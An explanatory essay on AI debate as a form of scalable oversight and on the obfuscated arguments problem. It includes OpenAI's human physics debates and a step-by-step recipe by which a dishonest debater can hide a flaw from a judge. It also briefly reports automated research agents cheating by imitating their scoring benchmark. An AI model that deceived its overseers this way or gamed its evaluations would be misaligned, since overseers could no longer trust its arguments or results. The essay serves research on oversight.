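# The obfuscated arguments problem and whether smarter judges can overcome it

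## AI debate and the job of the judge

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, who may know far less than either of them, decides which one wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train systems more capable than their supervisors. One weakness of the method is the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater with a false answer can sometimes build an argument so large that its opponent cannot find the mistake in it, even when the opponent is sure there is one.

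### Checking work that people could not produce

Developers train language models partly by rewarding outputs that a person or another model rates highly. This works as long as the rater can tell good work from bad. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of giving accurate feedback when raters have limited skill and time. The problem has become pressing in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because AI systems have begun to do some of that research.

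Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model, checked the score and started again, for up to 48 hours. Experienced human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, though the humans had no chance to revise theirs. Each winning method was the best of roughly 150, too many for a person to inspect by rerunning them. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored. Some agents had built training data to imitate the benchmark that would score them.

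Researchers could test those methods on benchmarks, so nobody had to judge the research by reading it. Much alignment research has no such benchmark. For instance, a researcher may need to decide whether a model's good behaviour on an honesty test is evidence of how a more capable model will behave in real use. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that human judgement on questions like this is systematically flawed, and that AI authorship will make the errors harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Eventually the research may rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

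*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI company might use an AI system for research. Developers send a research question to the system in an offline datacentre. The system works for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take people one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Somebody then has to decide whether to believe the paper, or at least whether to reward the system for it. Buhl and colleagues propose training the system through debate.

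### The debate game

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making statements of about a sentence each, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum. The debaters are usually two copies of one model, and training adjusts both to win more often.

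The training matters more than any single transcript. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that a win is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser raised every relevant criticism. Developers run many debates to train a model that gives correct answers in the first place, and they can drop the debate after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes recent experiments at Google DeepMind in which only the first debater's opening answer is kept for use.

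Each debater may choose its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either to lie. Whether training favours honesty depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Researchers usually test this claim by assigning an honest debater to defend the true answer and a dishonest debater to defend a false one. If the honest debater wins reliably, training gives models an incentive to be honest.

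### One path through a tree

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. An AI system has written a large change to a program, and the judge has to say whether the change is correct. One debater defends it and the other acts as a code reviewer. The exchange might go like this:

1. The reviewer claims that one function in the change returns the wrong value on a particular input.
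2. The defender works through the function on that input, line by line, and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks out a single line, a call to a library (ready-made code that the change relies on), and claims that the library does not behave as the defender assumed.
4. The defender cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

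Now the judge can look up in a minute which version the live system runs, without having read the change, which the judge might not have understood.

This exchange is part of a much larger argument. The claim that the change is correct depends on claims about each of its functions, which depend on claims about particular inputs, which depend on claims about single lines, and so on. An argument laid out this way, as a claim supported by subclaims that have subclaims of their own, is a *decomposition tree*. The claims at the bottom, such as the one about the library version, are called *steps* and are small enough for the judge to check directly. If every claim is split into ten subclaims, five rounds of splitting give a tree with 100,000 steps, of which the debate above reaches one.

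The judge can learn something about the other 99,999 steps by checking one, because an opponent who wanted to win chose it. If the reviewer knows of a bug, it will steer towards the bug, so if the step at the end of its path is sound, there was probably nothing better to attack. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. An amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end, and so can learn from one game which of two professionals is probably stronger. The amateur relies on both players knowing what they are doing, just as a judge who sees only one path relies on the reviewer knowing where to look. A reviewer who only suspects a bug somewhere has to pick a path more or less at random, and a sound step at the end of it then gives the judge almost no evidence about the rest of the tree.

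### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues supported the hope with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. Polynomial time is a common rough standard for what a computer can do in practice. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, which can be astronomical. One example is working out perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

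The theorem holds that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which debate gives the right answer, provided that both debaters play perfectly and the number of statements is itself polynomial. On its own, such a judge can answer only the questions that it can work out in polynomial time. With the help of a single AI system that supplies an answer and evidence for it, the judge can handle questions whose answers are easy to check once somebody has found them (the class NP). An opponent adds the rest. Write q for the question, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the debaters' statements in turn, and H for the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that the first debater wins. The first debater can force a win exactly when

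∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, when there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on to the end, that leaves the judge on the first debater's side. Every problem in PSPACE can take this form.

Counting prime numbers shows how little the judge has to do. Suppose a debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below 2²⁰⁰, a 61-digit number. She also states how many there are below 2¹⁹⁹, the halfway point, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half whose count is wrong. Alice splits that half in two, Bob picks again, and after 200 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge does a few hundred additions and subtractions and tests that one number, and Alice loses if her first count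 was wrong.

But Bob could pick the false half each time only because he knew the true counts. For numbers of n binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) operations. Here that is about 10³⁰, or some 40,000 years on a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second. This running time doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies, and they listed unlimited debaters and an error-free judge among the simplifications that later theory should remove. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the assumption of unlimited debaters too strong.

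According to Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, the hope was that a capable model, even without unlimited power, could represent a problem compactly and use that representation to find its way around a tree far too large to write out. After running debates between humans in 2020, they came to think this too optimistic, because the dishonest debater could often produce obfuscated arguments. An *obfuscated argument* supports a false claim and contains an error that both debaters know is there but neither can locate efficiently. The honest debater can truthfully say that some step is false but cannot say which, and nearly every step the judge checks will turn out to be true.

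### Judge and lone checker

A more intelligent judge might help with such arguments a little, decisively, or not at all. The 2018 proposal gives some reason to think that the judge's ability matters. Irving and colleagues read their theorem as implying that, above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' capacity is practically the only limit on what debate can settle. They did not know whether people are above that threshold, but they noted that people may differ in how well they judge, and suggested picking out the better judges or teaching people to improve. Others would go further and raise human intelligence by biological means, which would give an *enhanced judge*, more intelligent than that person would otherwise have been. The judge may also be a machine, in which case the question is whether a stronger model would judge better. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI models to do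 most of the judging in training, since one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), while people design the rules and audit the results.

Filan asked Barnes whether a really smart listener would simply notice the flaw when a debater dodges criticism in free-form argument. Barnes thought the difficulty was "a bit more fundamental than that". If two physicists discuss a problem that a listener does not understand at all, and each says the other has made a mistake, even a listener with excellent comprehension can only guess which accusation to pursue. The physicists know which mistake is real, so Barnes's remedy was to let the debaters choose which point to examine. That works for evasion, but it requires a debater who knows where the mistake is.

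So it matters whether the intelligent person is judging a debate or checking an argument alone. A judge rules between two debaters, at least one of whom is trying to bring the dispute to a point where the truth is plain. A lone checker has nobody to point out flaws and must search the argument for them.

A debate judge can have far less to check than someone working alone. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a debate a judge has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time*. In one of their protocols, a debater writes out the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the opponent names one that went wrong. The judge reads the name, the operation's two inputs and its claimed output. This takes log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation of s operations, or about 33 bits for a billion operations. A lone checker looking for a single bad operation might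 have to check all of them. The calculation again assumes all-powerful debaters, so the opponent always names a bad operation if there is one.

Irving and colleagues describe a case closer to what a person might face. The debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied, and one of them claims that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. They eventually agree on three statements and dispute only whether a fourth follows from them. A judge with basic mathematical training could perhaps rule on that without knowing what the terms mean. If neither debater had pointed to the lemma, the same judge would have to learn the field and read the proof. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they say that whether people are good enough judges is an empirical question.

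A judge's intelligence plausibly matters more when searching for an error than when ruling on one small step. Ruling on a small step takes enough ability to get it right, and ability beyond that may add little, although a judge who could take in larger steps would at least shorten the debate tree. A judge searching thousands of pages alone could benefit greatly from a sharper sense of what looks wrong. An obfuscated argument pushes the judge towards this kind of search because the honest debater can't say where the error is. The judge then has to look for an error that neither debater has been able to find, even though both are probably more capable than the judge.

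## The human debates in which the problem was found

Researchers at OpenAI came across obfuscated arguments in a project, begun in the second half of 2019, in which people played every part in debates about physics. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the project in *Writeup*. Paying a physicist for answers that look good to a layperson encourages lazy and wrong answers, just as training an AI system on human ratings can. If debate rules can draw honest answers from human experts, similar rules might work in training AI systems. If they can't, debate will probably also fail with AI systems that know more than any physicist.

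### People in place of AI systems

The honest and dishonest debaters were team members and contractors who knew more physics than the judges. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted questions that smart, attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters could reliably get right, and that no single argument could settle. A question about slinkies caused trouble because nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation for the behavior shown in videos.

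At first the team showed free-text debates to many online workers. It planned to compare their accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could ask the debaters questions. The debates still did not work reliably, "even with very smart and motivated judges who spent ~an hour".

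That is the closest the project came to testing abler judges, and the result is discouraging. But these debates had few rules, and Barnes and colleagues describe the failure as dishonest debaters dodging questions. Barnes later thought the team had fixed this by changing the rules. The team then aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. Beating a baseline would not be enough, because training requires honesty to have a large and systematic advantage.

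By August 2020 the team was ready for people to try to break its debate rules. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes advertised for dishonest debaters who were good at physics, very good at argument and deception, and convinced that some dishonest strategy ought to win. They would face trained honest debaters. The team offered the honest debaters $30 an hour, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. A judge would have five minutes to rule on the final round.

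Workers recruited as judges through the platform Positly gave poor judgements at first, apparently because they were inattentive or weak at critical reasoning. Barnes and Christiano describe the screening that followed, which combined a short test of attention and critical reasoning with a physics quiz much easier than the debate questions. To be accepted, people had to score five out of five on critical reasoning and get at least one of the easy physics problems wrong. The physics condition ensured that the debate questions would be hard for them. The judges were therefore careful reasoners who knew little physics, which is roughly the position people would be in when supervising an AI system that knows more than they do.

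### Tactics that the rules could stop

The team ran debates, looked at how the dishonest side was winning, wrote a rule against it and ran more debates. The first problem was evasion. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. Debaters often ended up repeating the most appealing part of their case, and the judge lost track of which objections had been answered.

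The remedy was structured debate. Each debater makes an argument of two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and attaches objections to the other's argument. A debater may concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last round, which should concern a narrow point.

Such short statements made it easier to shift the meaning of a word. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. An increase would make the water spill if "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, but then the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could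 answer an objection to one meaning by switching to the other.

Cross-examination deals with this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent, saved at the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. It has to settle on one or give inconsistent answers that the questioner can show to the judge. Human debaters can't be copied, so they replayed the debate when an answer surprised their opponent. In another version, they brought in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

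A dishonest debater could also stall. When chance decided who picked the next topic, that debater could return to the same question at every turn, and the debate might never reach a step the judge could check. Under recursion payments, a debater loses a small part of their score each time they choose where the debate goes next. Barnes explained on Filan's podcast, AXRP, that this favours honesty because a debater who knows of a real mistake can recover the lost points by reaching it and winning, while one who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and finds nothing.

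A subtler problem was that debaters could win by overstating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater gives it 98% and the dishonest debater gives it 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. With a logarithmic rule, over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater would gain about 2 points on the honest one from the 98 true claims and lose about 10.6 from the two false ones.

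They added other, similar rules. One let the debaters also argue about whether the claims, if true, supported the answer, because a dishonest debater might make only true claims that together gave a false impression.

### The argument that got past them

Barnes had run into an early case of the problem in 2019 while arguing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. As the honest debater, Barnes was confident that without friction both jets must reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. As the dishonest debater, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid moves faster, to argue that one pipe had the higher pressure and would squirt further. Bernoulli's principle also applies only when no energy is lost, so the dishonest argument had to contain a mistake. The honest debater was fairly sure of this but could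 not identify the mistake.

A judge might well have sided with the perpetual-motion argument, which is short and persuasive. The team did not want to rely on that, because debate was meant to spare the judge from weighing two large arguments as a whole.

In the debates of 2020, a dishonest debater could produce this situation on purpose, by repeatedly resting the false answer on subclaims that neither debater could confidently call true or false. The rules against the earlier tactics don't stop this:

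- The dishonest debater has no need to evade questions or shift meanings. Every claim can be precise, and the debater can defend each one and answer cross-examination consistently.
- Structured debate narrows the dispute to one step, but the honest debater doesn't know which branch leads to the false one.
- Recursion payments reward a debater who knows where the mistake is. An honest debater who doesn't know has to pay for guesses.
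- A scoring rule lets the honest debater say, accurately, that each step is probably true but has a small chance of being false. This pays off on average, but only through the rare debate that lands on the false step. In most debates the step is true, and the dishonest debater, who was surer of it, comes out slightly ahead.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that they could trust an argument only if a roughly random search would expose it when it was wrong. Such a search works if the argument is small or would fail only if it had many flaws. Debate might still let people check arguments too large for them to follow unaided, but those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

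### Icebergs, a train and a ball on a string

Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees for three of the physics problems, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers below a node are supposed to imply the dishonest answer at that node. A tree has a flaw if a dishonest answer does not follow from those below it or is obviously worse than the honest answer. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every node, because at all of the early forks it was unclear which half of the tree contained it. They thought they could build similar trees for every physics question they had been studying.

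Honest debaters' argument trees were long too, so a judge could not simply distrust long arguments. One honest tree had around 30 nodes with less than half of it written out. Another, for a problem about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes when only one of its branches had reached a step the judge could check. The honest debater would probably have lost that debate if it had been decided on one particular node, because they had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. They would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

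The debaters' probabilities made the judge's task even harder. In the partly written honest tree, the largest disagreement about any step was between roughly 100% from the honest debater and 96% from the dishonest one. By doubting every step that slightly, the dishonest debater can cast doubt on the whole argument, because thirty independent claims with a 96% chance each have only about a 29% chance of all being true.

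The judge often had to be at least 99% confident that such a step was true to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. The threshold is so high because of the scoring rule. If the honest debater gives the step a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest debater gives it 96%, a logarithmic rule favours the honest debater only when the judge is more than about 98.9% sure. A judge who is 97% sure of a true step is doing well by ordinary standards but would still favour the dishonest debater.

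A more able judge could plausibly help here by being justifiably more confident about the small steps in an argument. That would help honest debaters defend true arguments, but it would not reveal where the error is in a false one.

### Why the judge can't tell them apart

A *conjunctive* argument fails if any one of its steps is false. When such an argument is very long, the judge sees nearly the same thing whether its conclusion is true or false. One debater says that a flaw is unlikely enough for the judge to trust the argument, and the other says that a flaw is too likely. Every step the judge checks is true if the honest debater built the argument, but almost every step is true even if the dishonest debater built it. To tell these cases apart reliably, the judge would have to check so many steps that there would be little point in holding a debate.

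Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that an argument is obfuscated. A mismatch between the argument and how the debater reached the answer isn't a reliable sign, because honest arguments may have it too. A physicist may see at once which approach will solve a problem, through an instinct built up over years. The judge doesn't share that instinct, so the physicist has to justify it or make a longer argument that doesn't rely on it. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justified in being 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

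The honest debater could also try to persuade the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw in the argument if there were one. If the judge had good reason to believe this, the opponent's failure to name a flaw would be evidence for the argument. But the honest debater may not know whether the opponent would have found one, or may know it only from experience that is hard to pass on.

A reader of the 2020 post suggested that the honest debater could get round this by starting a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be no more than having done a lot of physics problems and sensing that this approach gets messy. Barnes also pointed out that the argument need only look sound to the judge, so an expert's suspicion doesn't help unless the expert can explain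 it to the judge.

This could depend a good deal on what the judge knows. Barnes said on AXRP that a mechanics argument might look fishy to someone who knows that arguments from energy are generally simpler than arguments from forces. Barnes would have no idea which argument strategies were reasonable in quantum physics. A judge with experience of the field could share the expert's suspicion without a step-by-step case for it. An enhanced judge might gain that experience faster than other people, but intelligence alone would not give them it. The 2020 screening selected for people who lacked that experience.

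### What the team did not measure

The evidence from these debates is weaker than their influence suggests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, still cites the 2020 work as the source of a "major obstacle" for debate. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what the team had done. Its members had made up some obfuscated arguments, looked them over and judged that with practice they could get good at producing them. The team did not systematically test how often the tactic won, and Barnes said "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this".

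The team also did not systematically show the arguments to other experts. A reader asked about this after noticing that, in the ball-on-a-string tree, the honest debater had doubted every part equally, as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would. The gap is important because two particular debaters' failure to find an error is not strong evidence that another physicist could not find one in an afternoon. Barnes wanted people to run such tests but noted that AI systems might be better than people at building these arguments, so AI debaters might fool human experts even if human debaters failed to.

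The team did not compare judges by ability. Everyone who passed the screening had full marks on the reasoning test, so the scores could not have shown whether better reasoners made better judges.

In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes raised two further doubts. The first was that the general method for building obfuscated arguments might not work for every false claim, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together. The second was that the honest debaters of 2020 might have used the wrong tactics. By relying more on independent lines of evidence, they could perhaps have built more *stable* arguments, whose conclusions survive small errors in the subclaims. On the iceberg question, for example, an honest debater might offer an argument from forces, an argument from energy, and the result of a kitchen experiment,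 so that the answer would still have support if one of them contained a mistake. If either doubt is correct, the 2020 debates made the problem look worse than it is.

### What a better experiment would need

Irving replied that he hoped for more debate experiments with human participants and more sets of test questions that probe for obfuscated arguments. In his view, the experiments since the original debate paper had been too underpowered to detect the problem, which had held back detailed work on it. Barnes argued for testing whether better-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate reach the right answer very reliably. An experiment that looks for a statistically significant gain over a baseline needs many debates, which leaves few resources for each one and keeps it shallow. Irving said the high standard of reliability had set Barnes's experiments apart from some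 of the later ones.

No replication of the 2020 debates seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent human study is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 507 people online across five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. In the basic experiment, each person judged one debate alone, and accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy started low partly because, by design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

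That is good evidence that a short debate can correct some mistaken beliefs, but Barnes considered this kind of gain over a baseline too weak a standard, and the result is far below the 90% that the OpenAI team was aiming for. The debaters had no argument trees, and three short turns leave little room to hide an error among dozens of steps. Still, among judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, only 75% were right. Judging a whole topic is harder than judging a single step, but the honest trees of 2020 often needed a judge who could be 99% sure and correct.

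Other human studies have not tested the problem either. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 using only AI systems' arguments, not the scientific articles. Carro and colleagues describe earlier work in which short debates did not help people answer questions about a text, and later work in which debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In that setting a debater can often settle a dispute by quoting the right passage, but an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has nothing comparable to quote. To find out whether more able judges do better, researchers would have to give judges of different measured ability the same mixture of honest and obfuscated argument trees, with enough time to work through them.

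## Why both debaters can know a flaw exists and neither can find it

The physics debates did not show whether a better physicist would have found the error quickly. Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from arithmetic, in which finding the error would require solving a problem nobody is known to have solved.

### A number with secret factors

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Its makers multiplied two large primes to produce it and kept the primes secret. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. It does, and the honest debater can show this in under a second without finding one.

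One way to do so uses a theorem of Fermat's. If an odd number N is prime, then dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. RSA-2048 also fails this test, which takes a computer about 2,000 multiplications. The honest debater reports this result and adds a proof consisting of a lemma and an argument that, given the lemma, any odd number that fails the test is composite.

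The dishonest debater has to argue that the number has no factors. Any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater can split the range up to the square root in two and claim that neither part contains a prime factor. For 91, the range is 2 to 9. The debater might claim that there is no prime factor from 2 to 5, which is true, and none from 6 to 9, which is false because 7 is a factor. For RSA-2048, the candidates have up to 309 digits, and the debater chooses the boundary so that the factor seems equally likely to be on either side. One of the two claims is false, but Fermat's test doesn't show which.

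An honest debater who could always tell which denial was false could factor the number. They would pick the half with the false denial, make the opponent split it, and repeat until, after about 1,024 rounds, only the factor remained. So a debater who can't factor RSA-2048 can't reliably follow the error down the tree. If they guess at each fork, they will almost certainly end up at a small range that contains no factor, where the dishonest debater's denial is true.

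The honest debater knows from Fermat's theorem that the conclusion is false, but the opponent's argument is about ranges of candidate factors. The theorem provides a quick test that doesn't search those ranges, so it can't show which of them contains the factor.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, insisting that some step must be wrong without saying which. Barnes and Christiano describe the two positions as almost symmetrical, but they didn't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that a mistake in a proof about a primality test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that none exists. A reader of their post asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest argument. In a later comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes attributed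 the difference between the two arguments to the debaters' knowledge as well as the arguments' size. The debaters' mathematical concepts let them see quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, but they have no such shortcut for ranges of factors.

### Is factoring really hard?

*Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, listed RSA-2048 as unfactored on 1 December 2026. The largest number factored from the RSA Factoring Challenge is RSA-896, which has 270 digits. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reported that an Anthropic researcher factored it in September using Claude and idle graphics processors (GPUs). The work took about 30 GPU-years. By the website's extrapolation, factoring RSA-2048 with the same algorithm would take about 35 billion times as much work, or roughly a trillion GPU-years.

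Announcements since then have made it less clear whether RSA is secure. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not say which systems are affected. The US National Security Agency had referred to the discoveries three days earlier. The cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, took the agency's advice to mean that 256-bit elliptic curves, which do not rely on factoring, are probably much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might be fine for now. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites the *Financial Times* for the view that the discovery does not affect RSA. By contrast, Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, quotes the chief executive of the internet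 company Cloudflare warning people about "anything that uses RSA". None of these sources reports that anyone has factored RSA-2048.

Even if a particular number stays unfactored, factoring is only assumed to be hard, because nobody has proved that no fast method exists. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that for many schemes, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains an open question. A proof that factoring is hard would be a very strong result. Since anyone can check a proposed factor by division, the proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose answers are easy to check cannot be solved quickly.

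Obfuscated arguments in general depend on a similar assumption, that some searches are hard even when the answer would be easy to check. If every flaw that is easy to check were also easy to find, the honest debater could point it out. Nearly all computer scientists believe that some searches are hard in this way. If someone discovered a fast method for factoring, the example would only need a different hard problem.

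### A recipe for false claims

Barnes and Christiano sketched a method that a dishonest debater might use on any subject. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantive enough that assuming it when it is false would help support the false answer. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and does the same for these new claims. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to defend the false answer easily.

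Suppose both debaters have seen a program crash, so they know it contains a bug, and the dishonest debater has to argue that the program is correct. A suitable subclaim might be that the half of the program that reads the input is correct. If the bug is in that half, the subclaim is false. If the bug is elsewhere, the subclaim is true, and the mistake is in the inference from "this half is correct" to "the whole program is correct". Debaters who have no idea where the bug is will think the two cases equally likely.

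The 50% matters because the honest debater would do better with any information about which branch to choose. If they could pick the right branch 90% of the time, they would get through ten forks without a mistake in about 35% of debates. At 50%, they would do so in about 0.1%.

### The recipe in formal logic

Barnes and Christiano also gave a version in formal logic, where one can prove that there is exactly one error. In logic, "X implies Y", written X ⇒ Y, is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false.

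Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend. The debater picks some proposition A that has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

- A
- A ⇒ F

Because F is false, A ⇒ F is false if A is true, and true if A is false. So exactly one of the claims A and A ⇒ F is false, and it is equally likely to be either.

The honest debater now challenges one of the claims, and the dishonest debater has to support it. To support A, the dishonest debater picks another proposition B with a 50% chance of being true, and claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To support A ⇒ F, they pick a proposition C in the same way, and claim C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). In each case, the two new claims together imply the one above them. The tree now has four claims at the bottom, and which of them is false depends on A, B and C:

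| A | B | C | The only false claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| false | true | either | B ⇒ A |
| false | false | either | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| true | either | true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | either | false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

In the first row, B is true and A is false, so B ⇒ A is false. The claim (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A is true because its premise is false. A ⇒ F is true for the same reason, so any claim that something implies A ⇒ F is also true, including both claims involving C. The other rows work in the same way. If A, B and C are independent and each has a one in two chance of being true, each row has a probability of one in four.

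The debater can split any claim X into two parts, P ⇒ X and (P ⇒ X) ⇒ X, where P is a new proposition. If X is true, both parts are true. If X is false, exactly one part is false: P ⇒ X if P is true, and (P ⇒ X) ⇒ X if P is false. Splitting each part again in the same way produces 2^d steps after d levels. If the original claim is false, exactly one of these steps is false, and each has a 1 in 2^d chance of being that step. The chance is 1 in 1,024 at ten levels, about one in a million at twenty, and about one in a billion at thirty.

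This takes the dishonest debater little work because the debate follows only one path. The debater needs one new proposition per level, or twenty for a tree with a million steps. The honest debater would have to search the whole tree. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that if there is no better way to break the claim down, any debate protocol needs on the order of 2^d queries to find the false step. The proof does not depend on factoring being hard, but it assumes that the debaters can use human judgement only as a black box, by asking questions and receiving answers.

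The honest debater doesn't know which part to attack because they don't know whether P is true. When X is false, P ⇒ X is true exactly when P is false, and the other part is true exactly when P is true. In an argument twenty levels deep, the debater would need to settle twenty propositions, one per fork, to go directly to the false step. In the RSA example, settling these propositions amounts to finding the binary digits of the secret factor. The first digit determines which half of the range contains the factor, the second which quarter, and so on.

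The dishonest debater therefore needs propositions that neither side can settle, arranged so that the judge can still check the lowest-level steps. The number RSA-2048 meets both requirements, because nobody knows the digits of its factors, but anyone with a computer can check whether a given candidate divides it. The logical construction assumes that suitable propositions are available and does not give a way to find them for a claim about icebergs, or about whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

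### What limited computing power does to the theorem

In the 2018 theorem, debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the false branch. Barnes and Christiano later used cross-examination to extend the result from PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time. Such a proof can be too long to read out in a debate, but cross-examination lets the opponent ask about any part of it and expose a debater who is making it up.

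Both results need debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have only polynomial time, people can trust only answers in a class called MA, for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin supplies a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. Arthur may choose at random what to check, and has a small chance of error. In practice, these are roughly the answers supported by arguments short enough for someone to write out and check in full.

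The opponent may have exponentially many possible replies, and in polynomial time it can try only a tiny fraction of them. Its failure to find a flaw is therefore weak evidence that none exists, unless flaws would be common or the opponent has some other way of knowing where to look.

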